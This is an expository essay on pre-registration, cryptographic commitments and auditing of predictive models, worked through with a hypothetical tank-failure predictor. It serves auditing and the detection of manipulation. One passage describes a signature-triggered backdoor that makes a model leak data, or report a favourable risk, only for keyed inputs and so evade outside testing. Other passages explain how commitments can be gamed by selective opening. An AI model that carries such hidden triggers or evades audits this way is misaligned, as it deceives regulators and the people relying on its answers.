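When they read the registrations, they found that about a third of the estimates in the registered articles concerned outcomes that the registration did not mention. Some entries, such as "female empowerment" or "business practices", were so broad that dozens of measures would fit them. As a result, more of the published estimates matched the registration when it was vague (74%) than when it was specific (68%). A high rate of agreement between plan and paper can therefore be a sign of a vague plan. If the tank record contained only "a weakly informative prior based on engineering experience",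 the designer could report 4.5%, 2.4% or 0.8% and claim to have followed the record.

Even so, Brodeur and colleagues found no clear link between specific wording in a pre-registration and less p-hacking at the 5% cutoff. Specific wording makes a departure from the plan visible, but only to someone who compares the plan with the published paper.

### Who compares the plan with the paper

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 against their protocols or registry entries. All five journals endorsed CONSORT, a reporting standard under which authors should report every planned outcome and declare any change. The team counted a switched outcome as correctly reported if the authors had declared it.

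Fifty-eight of the 67 trials (87%) had discrepancies that broke the standard. The authors correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the planned secondary ones. They also added 365 new outcomes without saying so, more than five per trial. The problem was already well known. A 2015 review covered 27 earlier studies of the same kind, and in the median study 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. In the studies that checked the direction of the switches, half of the trials that switched outcomes had done so in favour of significant results.

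The team wrote a letter to the journal about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter, while *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days. Editors at the *New England Journal* replied that they used their own judgement about which outcomes to report, and editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that switching was acceptable if it didn't affect the main results. Most of the letters were never published, even though all the documents needed for the comparison were public and the journals had promised to uphold the standard.

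The work was also slow. Each trial took one to seven hours, and at least two people checked it before a senior colleague repeated the extraction. The checks were reliable, since feedback on the published data revealed only two errors among 756 discrepancies, but few readers will spend hours checking each paper.

If a predictor's record is complete, an auditor can compare plan and result by running the program again, without having to judge whether two descriptions of an outcome mean the same thing. A person will still have to interpret some entries, such as the rule that only "comparable" tanks belong in the dataset. The auditor also needs the power to refuse an answer that doesn't match the plan, which Goldacre and colleagues lacked. For the tank, the regulator is the obvious choice of auditor, because it can take the tank out of service.

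### Deviations that nobody mentions

Researchers can have legitimate reasons to depart from the plan, such as losing participants, discovering mistakes in the plan, or finding that the data violate an assumption of the planned test. Following a flawed plan exactly can make a study worse, but readers can only judge a change if they know about it.

Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, compared 27 pre-registered studies in the journal *Psychological Science* with their plans. Twenty-five deviated from the plan, and only one disclosed all of its deviations. The team often found it hard to tell from the plans what the researchers had decided beforehand. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* reports a somewhat better rate in a very small sample, with four manuscripts (28%) either following the plan or disclosing every change.

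Part of the reason may be that disclosure can hurt researchers. In a survey of psychologists by Spitzer and Mueller (2023), *Registered report*, 45% of those who had never pre-registered a study feared that a deviation would damage its credibility. Among those who had pre-registered, 17% said they had experienced this problem. If disclosing a deviation counts against researchers and hiding it usually goes unnoticed, we would expect them to hide it. A regulator who treated every declared change to a predictor's record as suspicious would create the same incentive. It would make more sense to reject undeclared changes automatically and judge declared ones on their merits.

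The most embarrassing case is *High Replicability of Newly Discovered Social-behavioural Findings Is Achievable*, which John Protzko and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023. Four laboratories had discovered 16 effects, tested them in large registered studies and then tried to replicate one another's results. The team reported that 86% of the replications succeeded, and credited practices that included pre-registration. But all four laboratories used these practices, so the study had no comparison group and couldn't show that the practices caused the success.

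Critics then noticed that the paper claimed more registration than had taken place. The laboratories had registered the individual experiments, but nobody had registered the analysis behind the paper's central claim about replicability. The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. Its editors also cited incomplete reporting and measures chosen with knowledge of the data. The authors accepted that their statement about registration was wrong but disputed the other concerns. The retraction removes what had looked like some of the best evidence that pre-registration improves replicability, though it doesn't show that pre-registration fails to improve it.

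A predictor's designer could make the same mistake. She might commit to everything that produces an answer about a single tank, but choose how to compare the answers only after seeing them all. Her commitment then wouldn't cover the comparison behind her announcement that the predictor "finds this operator's tanks safer than average."

### Committing to a poor model

Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues made a more basic objection in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020). They argued that a test is informative only if a good theory connects the hypothesis to the data. Registering predictions doesn't improve a poor theory, and it adds little to a strong one, because the predictions follow from the theory and anyone can check them. People may also come to treat a registered study as a good one, which would take attention away from the theory.

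The objection applies to predictors. If the designer leaves the batch with bad welds out of her hypothesis space, publishing that space a year in advance does not correct the predictor's answer.

Defenders of pre-registration mostly concede this, but they reply that registration has a different purpose, to let readers judge how easily a prediction could have failed. The autism review gives the same reason for disclosing deviations. Someone who may adjust a poor model after every case can always make it fit, so readers may never see it fail unless the plan is fixed in advance. If a committed predictor gives each of a thousand tanks a 0.8% chance of failing and 40 fail, everyone can see that the model was wrong. Without the commitment, its designer could say that she would have used a different prior for those 40.

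This reply doesn't help with a single tank, because the regulator has to decide before the outcome is known.

The other half of the objection, that a strong theory needs no registration, doesn't apply to the tank, because no theory of tanks determines a single prior.

### Experiments on AI models

Pre-registration is still rare in AI research. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, note that the field's publication venues do not require it, and that workshops on it at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, attracted few submissions in 2020 and 2021. The two-phase form by Hofman and colleagues is one attempt to make it more common in predictive modelling. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes pre-registration for studies in which language models replace human participants and play economic games or respond to moral dilemmas.

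To show how much depends on the researcher's choices, she tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which makes 2,430 versions of the experiment. On an index where 0 means no anchoring, people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below 0, meaning that estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could pick versions that show human-like anchoring in three different model families and present them as a robustness check.

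The range exaggerates the problem somewhat. The five questions are different test items, so one would expect their results to vary somewhat even if nobody made questionable choices. The two most extreme of 2,430 results are also a poor guide to a typical one. Vaccaro calls the test illustrative and draws no conclusion about whether language models show anchoring.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured the effect on conclusions more directly in *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025). Social scientists often have a language model label texts, for example by political stance, and then run statistics on the labels. The team repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Judged against human labels, the best models of the time led to the wrong conclusion for about a third of the hypotheses, and small models for about half.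 Someone who wanted a particular result could usually get it by trying a few models and rewording the prompt.

### Why cheap reruns make registration more necessary

The economist John Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that pre-registration makes little sense for such experiments. When a run costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, they wrote, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Anyone who doubts a result can run the experiment again.

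Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion from the same prices. The expense of recruiting people limits how many versions of a study a researcher can try, and language models remove that limit. At Horton's prices, 20 versions cost $20 and take ten minutes. If each has a one in ten chance of giving the desired result, the chance that at least one does is 88%. The researcher can then publish that version, and anyone who reruns it will get the same result. Publishing the code doesn't reveal the 19 versions the researcher discarded. A skeptic could try other versions, but reviewers seldom have the time. The argument is stronger for a Bayesian predictor with a written formula, because trying another prior costs nothing.

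Researchers who use her form therefore state the exact model version, the sampling settings, the full text of every prompt, and the rules for retries, refusals and unreadable answers. For models that a company hosts, they also state the date of access, because the company may change a model without changing its name. So a predictor whose hypothesis generator runs on another company's servers could change without its designer doing anything. Plans may contain branches if the researcher writes down the conditions first. For example, she can register that she will switch to harder test items if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%.

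### Registering a whole set of models and prompts

Any single prompt is somewhat arbitrary, and fixing it in advance doesn't make it representative. Vaccaro suggests that researchers can instead register a set of models, prompts and settings, with a rule for combining the results, and then report all the results. A finding that holds in all three models tested is much better evidence than one that holds in three of six when the other three go unreported.

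The rule for combining estimates matters as much as the set they come from. Suppose the tank designer registers three wordings of the instructions for her hypothesis generator. With two of them, the generator misses the batch with bad welds and the estimate is 0.8%. With the third, it proposes the batch and the estimate is 3.8%. The tank passes if the rule is to report the median (0.8%) or the mean (1.8%), but fails if the rule is to report the highest estimate. If she can choose the rule afterwards, registering the set achieves very little.

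She can also lower the mean by adding near-copies of the wordings that miss the batch. Seven of them lower it from 1.8% to 1.1%. They don't affect the highest estimate, which she could lower only by leaving out the third wording. A worst-case rule is harder to manipulate in her client's favour, but it also makes the predictor more cautious with every wording she adds, and with a hundred wordings it would probably fail some good tanks.

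None of this stops a researcher from trying everything first and registering the version that worked. Vaccaro's form includes a question about how many prompts and models the researcher tried beforehand, and requires a statement that data collection has not begun. She accepts that people can lie on the form, but argues that a written record makes lying riskier. That risk is considerable in a drug trial, because patients, hospitals and ethics committees know when the trial started. But nobody else sees a designer spend ten minutes trying out prompts, and the only outside record may be in the usage logs of the company that hosts the model.

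## Publishing and dating the commitment

The tank designer's record proves little while the only copy is on her own computer, where she can edit the file and its date. She could publish it, so that other people have copies. If she wants to keep it secret for now, she can instead publish a commitment, which fixes the record's contents without revealing them.

### Hiding and binding

To make a commitment, the designer takes the record m and a random number r, computes a short value c = Com(m; r), and publishes c. To open it, she reveals m and r, and anyone can repeat the calculation and check that it gives c.

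A commitment scheme must be *hiding*, meaning that nobody can learn anything about m from c, and *binding*, meaning that the designer cannot find a different record m′ and a random number r′ that together produce the same c. No scheme can be both against someone with unlimited computing power. If only one record fits c, such a person can find it by trying every record and random number. If several records fit, the designer could find another one in the same way. Practical schemes rely on this search taking far too long.

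The simplest version uses a hash function:

c = SHA-256(m, r)

SHA-256 is a widely used hash function that outputs 256 bits. Changing Beta(1, 1) to Beta(1, 99) in the record changes about half of those bits. There are far more possible records than 256-bit values, so some records must share a value, but nobody knows a practical way to find two that do. A dishonest designer would have to write two records, one harmless and one favourable to her client, and vary their spacing until a version of one had the same hash as a version of the other. That would take around 2^128 attempts, or more than ten billion years on a billion machines each computing a trillion hashes per second.

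Hash functions get weaker with age. In 2017 researchers produced two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function. The tank question takes ten years to resolve, so the designer should be ready to file the same record again under a newer function if experts begin to doubt SHA-256. She also has to keep the exact file. If a text editor changes the line endings, the hash will no longer match, and she will appear to have cheated even though she was honest.

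A small programming mistake can undo the binding property. If the program joins r to the end of the record and accepts an r of any length, the designer can later claim that the record's last line was the beginning of r. She could, for example, drop a last line that required the regulator to treat a non-answer as a fail, without changing c. Giving r a fixed length prevents this.

### Guessing a secret prior

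The random number is needed because someone could otherwise guess the record and check the guess against c, even though nobody can run SHA-256 backwards. Suppose a tank operator can fill in everything in the record except the designer's prior, and knows she picked that from a published list of 1,000. If c is just the hash of the record, the operator can hash all 1,000 versions in a few milliseconds and see which one matches. OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *selective disclosure mechanics*, a guide to software for digital identity documents, gives the example of a hidden age. If the age must be between 18 and 100, an attacker needs at most 83 hashes to find it.

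With r included, the operator has to guess r as well as the prior. If r has 128 random bits, the operator would need up to 2^128 attempts for each of the 1,000 candidates. The guide requires r to be unpredictable, at least 128 bits long and never reused. Reuse is dangerous because opening one commitment reveals its r, and readers can then test their guesses against any other commitment that used the same r.

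### Opening one part at a time

The designer may want to show an auditor one training document and keep the rest secret. She could publish a separate commitment to each document, but for a million documents the list would be about 32 MB. A Merkle tree reduces the list to a single hash.

Suppose she divides her record into four parts: the prior, the generator settings, the data and the weights. She hashes each part with its own random number, which gives h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄. Then she hashes these in pairs:

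g₁ = H(h₁, h₂)  
g₂ = H(h₃, h₄)  
root = H(g₁, g₂)

She publishes only the root. To open the prior, she reveals the prior, its random number, h₂ and g₂. The auditor computes h₁ from the prior and its random number, g₁ from h₁ and h₂, and the root from g₁ and g₂. The auditor then checks that this root matches the published one. The other three parts stay secret.

Doubling the number of parts adds only one more hash to each opening. A tree with 20 levels can hold 2^20, or 1,048,576, documents, so opening one of them takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

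In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify a tree of this kind for public logs of website certificates. They put a 0 byte in front of each document before hashing it, and a 1 byte in front of each pair of hashes. Without these markers, someone could present a pair of hashes as a document, and the same root would fit two lists of different lengths. Unlike these public entries, a secret record needs random numbers, because opening the prior also reveals h₂, and the generator settings might be easy to guess.

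An auditor who checks training data this way should pick the documents at random. If 1% of a million documents are slanted, 300 random openings have a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 100 documents are slanted, the chance is 3%. The auditor also has to recognise a slanted document. An opening shows only that a document is in the tree, so if the designer left out a 21st tank because it failed, no opening will reveal that. To detect the omission, the auditor would need the designer's complete list and an independent one to compare it with, such as the regulator's register.

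### Filing every possible answer

Suppose someone claims he can predict the answers to ten yes-or-no questions. There are 2^10, or 1,024, possible sets of answers. He files a separate commitment to each, waits for the outcomes, and opens the one that turned out entirely right. Its date is genuine and its hash matches. The hiding property makes this trick possible, because nobody can see that a commitment contradicts the others until he opens it.

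With just three commitments, the tank designer can swap priors and still pass every check, although commitments were supposed to expose such swaps. On Monday she files separate commitments to Beta(1, 1), Beta(0.5, 0.5) and Beta(1, 99). When the question about the tank arrives on Thursday, she opens only the third, which gives 0.8%.

Scientists can do something similar with ordinary registrations. *How to Crack Pre-registration* describes two ways to make a registered study look successful: leaving out data that don't support the hypothesis, and "infinite re-experimenting", in which a researcher keeps repeating the experiment. Filing another commitment takes much less work than repeating an experiment.

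The obvious remedy is to allow one entry per predictor and have the operator name the predictor it will use, by entry number, before anyone knows the questions. If the designer has filed three entries, the operator must then choose one before seeing what each would give for the tank. Each entry must also contain only one predictor. Counting roots can't confirm this, because someone can put all 1,024 sets of answers into a single Merkle tree and publish one root. A fixed form with one place for the prior would help, provided an auditor eventually sees the whole tree.

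A public count of each person's entries lets readers judge how impressive a success is. Someone who guesses at random and files one set of answers has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. Filing eight different sets raises the chance to 0.8%, and filing 512 raises it to 50%. The count is only as reliable as the registry's identity checks, because the designer could file more sets under a colleague's name or through another company.

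A predictor's designer may not want to open every entry, so she could be required to open them all by a fixed date, just as the AI agents in *Foresight Arena* have to reveal their forecasts after a deadline. If she leaves any entry unopened, the regulator should treat every answer from that predictor as a fail, even if she says she has lost r, since anyone with an embarrassing entry could say that.

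### Who vouches for the date

A hash doesn't show when it was made. The designer can type "1 March" into a record in June, hash it, and get a valid commitment, so someone else has to confirm that the commitment c existed in March.

*Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (Fukushima, 2026) used the weakest kind of filing in its study of how groups of 32 language-model agents decide whether claims about the climate are true. Before each of three stages, Fukushima wrote a prediction or decision rule to a file and recorded the file's timestamp and SHA-256 hash in the project's own repository, which was not yet public. The paper describes these as "local records, not a third-party registry". The owner of a computer can set its clock, so the records show only that the files match the hashes, not when the files were written.

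Even so, one of the three records is easy to believe. Fukushima predicted that a wrong consensus would become impossible once agents read, on average, fewer than 6.4 of the 31 messages available. In 1,414 runs the correct side won less than half the time from every starting point, so the prediction failed, and people rarely backdate a prediction that failed. The date matters more for the last record, a rule for choosing eight claims to test on a second model, because the predictions for those claims matched the outcomes in 15 of 16 conditions. Nothing suggests that Fukushima wrote the rule afterwards, but a rule written afterwards could have picked the claims that worked, and a local timestamp cannot rule that out.

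With a public registry, someone other than the designer records the date. Researchers cannot modify a protocol after registering it on sites such as the Open Science Framework (OSF), according to *Boosting Immunity of the Registered Reports System in Psychology to the Pandemic*. Some registries also issue a permanent identifier that others can cite, as *A guide to open science practices for animal research* notes. The designer could file the full record in the registry or only c. Readers have to trust the registry's operator not to change an entry or its date.

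With a trusted timestamp, an authority receives only the hash, not the record, then adds the time and signs the two together. Anyone can check the signature. But the designer can get many timestamps without anyone else knowing, so this doesn't prevent selective opening. The authority could also sign a false date to help her.

The public logs that Laurie and colleagues specify make it harder to change past entries. Browsers use certificates to check that they have reached the real website, and the logs let website owners notice certificates wrongly issued in their name. The log's operator returns a signed timestamp for each new entry and publishes the root of a Merkle tree containing all entries so far. Suppose the regulator saved the root when the log had four entries, and the log now has seven. The operator sends one hash covering the last three entries. If hashing the old root together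 with that hash gives the new root, the first four entries are unchanged. For a log with a million entries, such a proof takes at most 21 hashes.

Laurie and colleagues point out that the method works for any kind of data, as long as there is a rule about what to accept. Their logs accept only certificates that trace back to an approved authority, which stops people from flooding the logs with junk. A log of predictors could accept only entries that have a number assigned by the regulator.

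A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of the log, showing one to the regulator and the other to the public. Laurie wrote in an earlier draft that people could detect this efficiently by comparing roots. Under the more cautious final specification, users should treat each log as a trusted third party, and the methods for checking this are left to other documents. Comparing roots works only if people who may have seen different versions do it, so the regulator might print the latest root in its weekly bulletin.

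| Where the designer files | Who vouches for the date | Can others count her entries? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own computer | Only she does | No | She can replace the file, the date and the hash |
| Public registry | The registry's operator | Yes, if it lists all entries and checks names | The operator can alter an entry |
| Timestamp authority | The authority | No | The authority can sign a false date |
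| Public log | The log's operator, and anyone who saved an earlier root | Yes, if it checks names | The operator can show people different versions until they compare roots |

None of these can show what the designer knew when she filed. *Campbell's Law Explains the Replication Crisis* warns that if journals reward pre-registration with badges, some scientists will register plans after they know the results, and that this fraud will be easy to conceal. *Big little lies*, a compendium of p-hacking strategies, notes that researchers sometimes write pre-registrations retrospectively. A designer would be doing the same if she filed on Monday after the client had described the tank to her over the phone on Sunday.

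The regulator can make this harder by controlling the questions. If its question form quotes c, the form must have been written after the commitment, because nobody could quote c before it existed. If the regulator also waits until filing closes and then picks at random which tanks to ask about, a phone call on Sunday helps much less.

### Publishing the predictor or keeping it secret

If the designer publishes everything, outsiders can look for a slant before anyone relies on the predictor's answers. They can recompute every estimate, try other priors, and notice that the data leaves out the batch with bad welds. The designer doesn't need a random number to hide the contents of the commitment, and she can't refuse to reveal them later.

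Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026) observe in *ZKBoost* that model providers are unwilling to reveal training data or model parameters because of privacy and intellectual property. Delaying disclosure doesn't resolve the privacy concern, since medical records must stay private even after the commitment is opened. The case for secrecy is weaker for a small formula like the tank predictor, because its whole record fits on a page and a competitor would learn little from it beyond an engineer's rule of thumb.

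Publishing a predictor also helps people who want a particular answer from it. Suppose a predictor simulates tanks and uses a published rule to compute its random seed from the text of the question. A tank near the 2% limit will pass with some seeds and fail with others, so an operator with a copy can add a comma, rerun the predictor, and submit the first wording that passes. If the predictor were secret, the operator would have to send each wording to the designer, who could count the attempts. The regulator can block this trick by writing the questions itself, but a person with a copy of a large model can search for many other weaknesses at leisure.

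A worse problem with secrecy is that people start using the answers before anyone has examined what produced them. Suppose the regulator passes 500 tanks because a secret predictor gives each a 0.8% chance of failing. After the tanks have been in service for two years, the designer opens her commitment, and everyone sees that she left out the bad batch and that the estimate should have been 3.75%. The regulator now has to expect about 19 failures within the ten years instead of 4.

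Letting outsiders put test questions to the predictor does not fully make up for secrecy, because such tests can miss deliberate cheating. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) shows this for differential privacy, a guarantee that a model reveals almost nothing about whether any one person's data was used to train it. In the paper's example, a dishonest provider reserves part of each input for a message and a digital signature that only someone with a secret key can produce. The program outputs the training data when the signature is valid and behaves normally otherwise, so a tester without the key would have to forge a signature to see any difference.

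The same construction would work for tanks. The designer could give reference numbers containing valid signatures to her client, and have the predictor return 0.8% for those numbers and 3.75% for all others. Outside testers would see only 3.75%. Committing to this predictor would fix the hidden rule in place without revealing it.

Melissaris et al. and Bell et al. both combine commitments with zero-knowledge proofs to let a provider prove certain facts about a secret model. A simpler compromise is to open different parts of a commitment to different people. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) standardised a way to do this for signed data files such as digital identity documents. The signed file contains hashes in place of the sensitive entries, and the holder sends each recipient the entries they need, along with the random numbers hashed with them.

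A predictor's designer could publish the prior, the hypothesis space and the rule for including data. These are short, and a slant in them would do the most damage. Before the regulator uses the predictor's first answer, she could let an auditor who has agreed to confidentiality inspect the weights and the data. She would have to publish who will see each part, and when, together with the commitment. If she could decide this later, she could reveal only the parts that make her look careful.

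## Limiting the choice among acceptable priors

Even if the designer may file only one entry, nobody else can tell how many priors she tried before filing it. If she expects a question about her client's tank, she can run a thousand defensible priors on her own computer in under a second and commit to the one that gives the lowest estimate, and her record will still pass every check.

Some companies that build language models have gained from the same kind of search. Chatbot Arena ranks models by people's votes between two anonymous answers. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a few preferred companies could test many variants there in private and publish only the best. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. A model that leads another by 50 points on the Arena's scale wins about 57% of the votes between them.

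### How far a search can move one answer

The figures in this example are illustrative and don't come from a published study. Suppose 1,000 candidate priors answer one question, and the log-odds of their answers, ln(p/(1 − p)), are independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest of the 1,000 lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, which is 1.62 in log-odds. If the average candidate gives 10%, which is −2.20 in log-odds, the highest has log-odds of about −0.58, which is 36%.

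| Priors tried | Largest shift in log-odds | Lowest answer, if the average is 10% | Highest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.42 | 6.8% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.77 | 4.9% | 19% |
| 100 | 1.25 | 3.1% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 2.2% | 36% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.43 | 1.0% | 56% |

The designer gets most of their influence from the first few acceptable priors, so limiting the number does little unless only a handful remain. A rule that cuts the number from a million to a thousand still lets the designer move a probability from 10% to 36%.

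She needs far fewer tries for the tank. Her record, including the bad batch, gave 3.75%. If the candidates centre on that figure, about one in ten falls below the 2% limit, so 20 tries give her an 87% chance of finding one.

She gains less when she wants to influence several answers at once. Half of the candidates err in her preferred direction on one question, a quarter do so on two independent questions, and one in 2^m on m of them. Choosing the direction of m answers therefore takes about 2^m candidates, so 1,000 candidates are enough for about ten. But each of those answers moves by only 0.4 on average, for example from 10% to 14%.

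These assumptions could be wrong in either direction. Real candidates resemble one another, and a thousand priors that differ only slightly offer hardly more choice than one. But the standard deviation could also exceed 0.5. It is 0.87 for the first three tank estimates (4.5%, 2.4% and 0.8%), although those three priors are a poor sample because they were picked to show disagreement.

### Why average accuracy hardly changes

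One might hope that a search like this would at least make the predictor noticeably less accurate. PAC-Bayes bounds, a family of theorems from machine learning, suggest that it need not. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".)

These theorems deal with a predictor that spreads its confidence over hypotheses according to some distribution ρ, which it may choose after seeing n records. They compare ρ with a prior π, which somebody has to fix before seeing the records. If the records and the new cases come independently from the same source, then with probability at least 1 − δ every ρ satisfies

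error on new cases ≤ error on the records + √[(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n]

Both errors are averages and lie between 0 and 1. KL(ρ‖π), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the sum of ρ(θ) × ln(ρ(θ)/π(θ)) over all hypotheses, and it measures how much ρ differs from the prior π.

The divergence accounts for the freedom to choose ρ after seeing the sample. For a single fixed hypothesis, the error on a large sample is probably close to the true error. Someone who picks the best of M hypotheses after seeing the sample has M chances of being misled. Keeping the total risk at δ means allowing each hypothesis a risk of only δ/M, which adds ln M to the numerator. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) presents the theorems as a generalization of this argument, in which the divergence replaces ln M. If π spreads its weight equally over M hypotheses and ρ puts all its weight on one of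 them, the divergence is exactly ln M.

The designer has to choose the prior first, because otherwise they could set π equal to ρ. The divergence would then be zero, however badly ρ overfitted the records. With 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, the formula would give an error term of just 0.020, but the theorem would no longer justify that figure.

Suppose instead that she lists K priors before seeing the records and picks one afterwards. The same argument applies. *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021) and *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) both split the allowed risk equally among the priors, which adds ln K to the numerator. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) allows an infinite list by giving each prior a weight in advance, with the weights adding up to one. Picking a prior with weight p then adds ln(1/p)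 instead.

Allowing a choice among K priors raises the error term only slightly, because the term depends on the logarithm of K. With 10,000 records, a divergence of 50 and δ = 0.05, the error term for one prior is √(58.3/20,000), or 0.054. For a million priors, ln K is 13.8, and the error term is 0.060. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) uses this method to choose settings, such as the width of the prior, after seeing the data. It rounds each setting to a 32-bit number, which allows about four billion values, and reports that adjustments of this kind typically have a negligible effect on the bound. In the example above, four billion priors would give an error term of 0.063.

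But the bound applies to an average. A rise of 0.006 could mean slightly worse answers everywhere or about 60 completely wrong answers in 10,000, and the designer's client needs only one wrong answer. The bound also covers only new cases from the same source as the records, so it does not apply to a tank from a batch missing from the records.

A good bound also doesn't show that the prior was neutral. Van Erven's *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* (2014) says the prior "need not have anything to do with prior beliefs". If the data don't fit a slanted prior, the bound is looser but still valid.

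### Twenty-nine analyses of one dataset

The arithmetic matters only if a designer can find many priors that reviewers would accept. There is little direct evidence on priors, but good evidence on the range of analyses that competent people will defend.

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams to use the same data to test whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The dataset covered 146,028 pairings of 2,053 players with 3,147 referees. The teams first worked separately, then commented on one another's methods without seeing the results, and could revise their analyses before submitting a final version.

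The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference. The median was 1.31, meaning that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not, so someone who wanted to report either conclusion could have found a qualified team to support it. Still, no team found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

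Some of the variation may have come from the choice of covariates, the other facts about players and referees that an analysis takes into account. Every team included the number of games, and the teams used 21 different combinations of 14 other covariates. Those 14 allow 16,384 combinations. Many would be hard to defend, but the teams had clearly not tried all the reasonable ones.

Neither the analysts' prior beliefs, nor their expertise, nor other analysts' ratings of the quality of each analysis readily explained the differences. This makes it less likely that a regulator could narrow the choice of priors by asking experts to reject the poor ones. Discussion helped somewhat more, because it revealed that some teams had included players' clubs and leagues in their models. The dataset gave each player's club and league only at the time of collection, but it counted red cards from his whole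 career up to then, and many players had probably moved during their careers. The organisers then asked the ten teams concerned to rerun their models without clubs and leagues.

The log-odds ratios in the study have a standard deviation of about 0.26. If a predictor's candidates varied by that much, the most extreme of 1,000 would move a probability of 10% to about 20%. Without the two largest estimates, one of which had a confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66, the standard deviation is 0.14. However, the teams had a large dataset, no client, and no reason to search for a particular answer, so a designer with 20 tank records and a preferred answer could shift the result further than they did.

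### The dispute over curve constants

Cryptographers have argued since the 1990s about how to choose constants that everyone has to trust. Much internet traffic relies on elliptic-curve cryptography, whose users typically share a few standard curves, each defined by a handful of constants. Cryptographers worry that a standard's author might know of a weakness that affects only a small share of curves, and search until they find a vulnerable one.

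The US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied several widely used curves, which the US standards agency NIST adopted. Anyone can check that the curves' coefficients came from hashing a seed, but SafeCurves' *Rigidity*, a web page on choosing curves, points out that the author could have tried any number of seeds. The check therefore doesn't verify that the curves were random, contrary to the standards documents. A cryptographer named Scott raised this objection in 1999, noting that if one curve in a million had a secret weakness, the NSA needed only to try a million seeds. Similarly, the hash of a predictor's record doesn't show how many other records were tried before that one was chosen.

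No outsider has found out where the NIST elliptic curve seeds came from. They are rumoured to be hashes of English sentences, but the man who picked them died in 2023. In *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, Valsorda offered $12,288 to anyone who recovers the sentences. Even an innocent choice can look suspicious if nobody records the reasons for it at the time.

A German group, Brainpool, responded in 2005 by deriving its seeds from the digits of π and e. Cryptographers call such constants "nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers" because an author can't have tampered with them. But the author still chooses which constant to use and how to turn it into a curve. In *How to manipulate curve standards*, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2014) tried to measure this freedom and concluded that an author following plausible rules could still aim for a property that only one curve in a million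 has.

In the 2015 revision, Bernstein and colleagues reported enumerating about a million natural-sounding procedures, and estimated that varying more choices would bring the total above a billion. Each choice offered only a few options, but ten choices with four options each give about a million combinations. In their experience, people who saw one finished procedure noticed only a few of the choices in it and found it inconceivable that a million alternatives could exist. They tested for a harmless pattern in place of a real weakness, and did not claim that anyone had sabotaged a particular standard.

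Someone who can choose among a million independent candidates has a 63% chance of finding one with a one-in-a-million property, according to the formula in *Failures in NISTs ECC standards* (2016).

The tank record has 14 rows. If ten of them had four defensible entries each, the designer could choose among about a million predictors, and a reviewer who saw only the finished record would probably notice few of the alternatives. The designer also has an easier task than a dishonest standards author, because she only has to run the predictor, while the standards author would have to know about a weakness that other cryptographers had missed.

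### Conventional priors

SafeCurves recommends rigid procedures, in which the author explains every choice and has few alternatives. For example, an author might take the smallest number that meets a published list of requirements. The site rates procedures on four levels, from "fully rigid" down to "trivially manipulatable". It places Brainpool's curves on the second level and the NIST curves on the third.

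Even at the top level, the author chooses the requirements. SafeCurves expects public research to produce agreement on these, but agreement takes time, and the people who propose requirements may have a stake in them. Daniel Bernstein, who helps run the site, designed one of the curves it rates as fully rigid. *How rigid is rigid enough?*, a message to an internet standards mailing list, asks whether any interesting property of curves occurs about once in 132, and gives an example that occurs about once in 50. An author choosing among a hundred or so alternatives could expect to find one with a property that common.

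The nearest thing to a rigid procedure for choosing a prior is a convention. The statistician Harold Jeffreys devised one, a formula that derives the prior from the data model. It gives equivalent results for annual and ten-year failure rates, so the designer can't gain anything by changing the scale. For the tank, it gives Beta(0.5, 0.5) and an estimate of 2.4%. Another convention, the uniform prior Beta(1, 1), gives 4.5%. With only two or three conventions to choose from, a designer can achieve little by searching privately.

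The choice among acceptable priors can still decide a close case. A tank with 30 clean records gets an estimated risk of 1.6% under Jeffreys's prior and 3.1% under the uniform prior. To prevent this, the regulator has to pick one convention for all tanks before anyone applies.

Using a conventional prior also means ignoring existing knowledge. If the engineer is right that about one tank in a hundred fails, using Jeffreys's prior will mean taking good tanks out of service until there are 25 clean records. Regulators may accept this, but it burdens honest operators too. Jeffreys's formula also applies only after somebody has written down a data model, so it would not prompt a designer to consider a batch with bad welds.

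### Drawing the choice by public lottery

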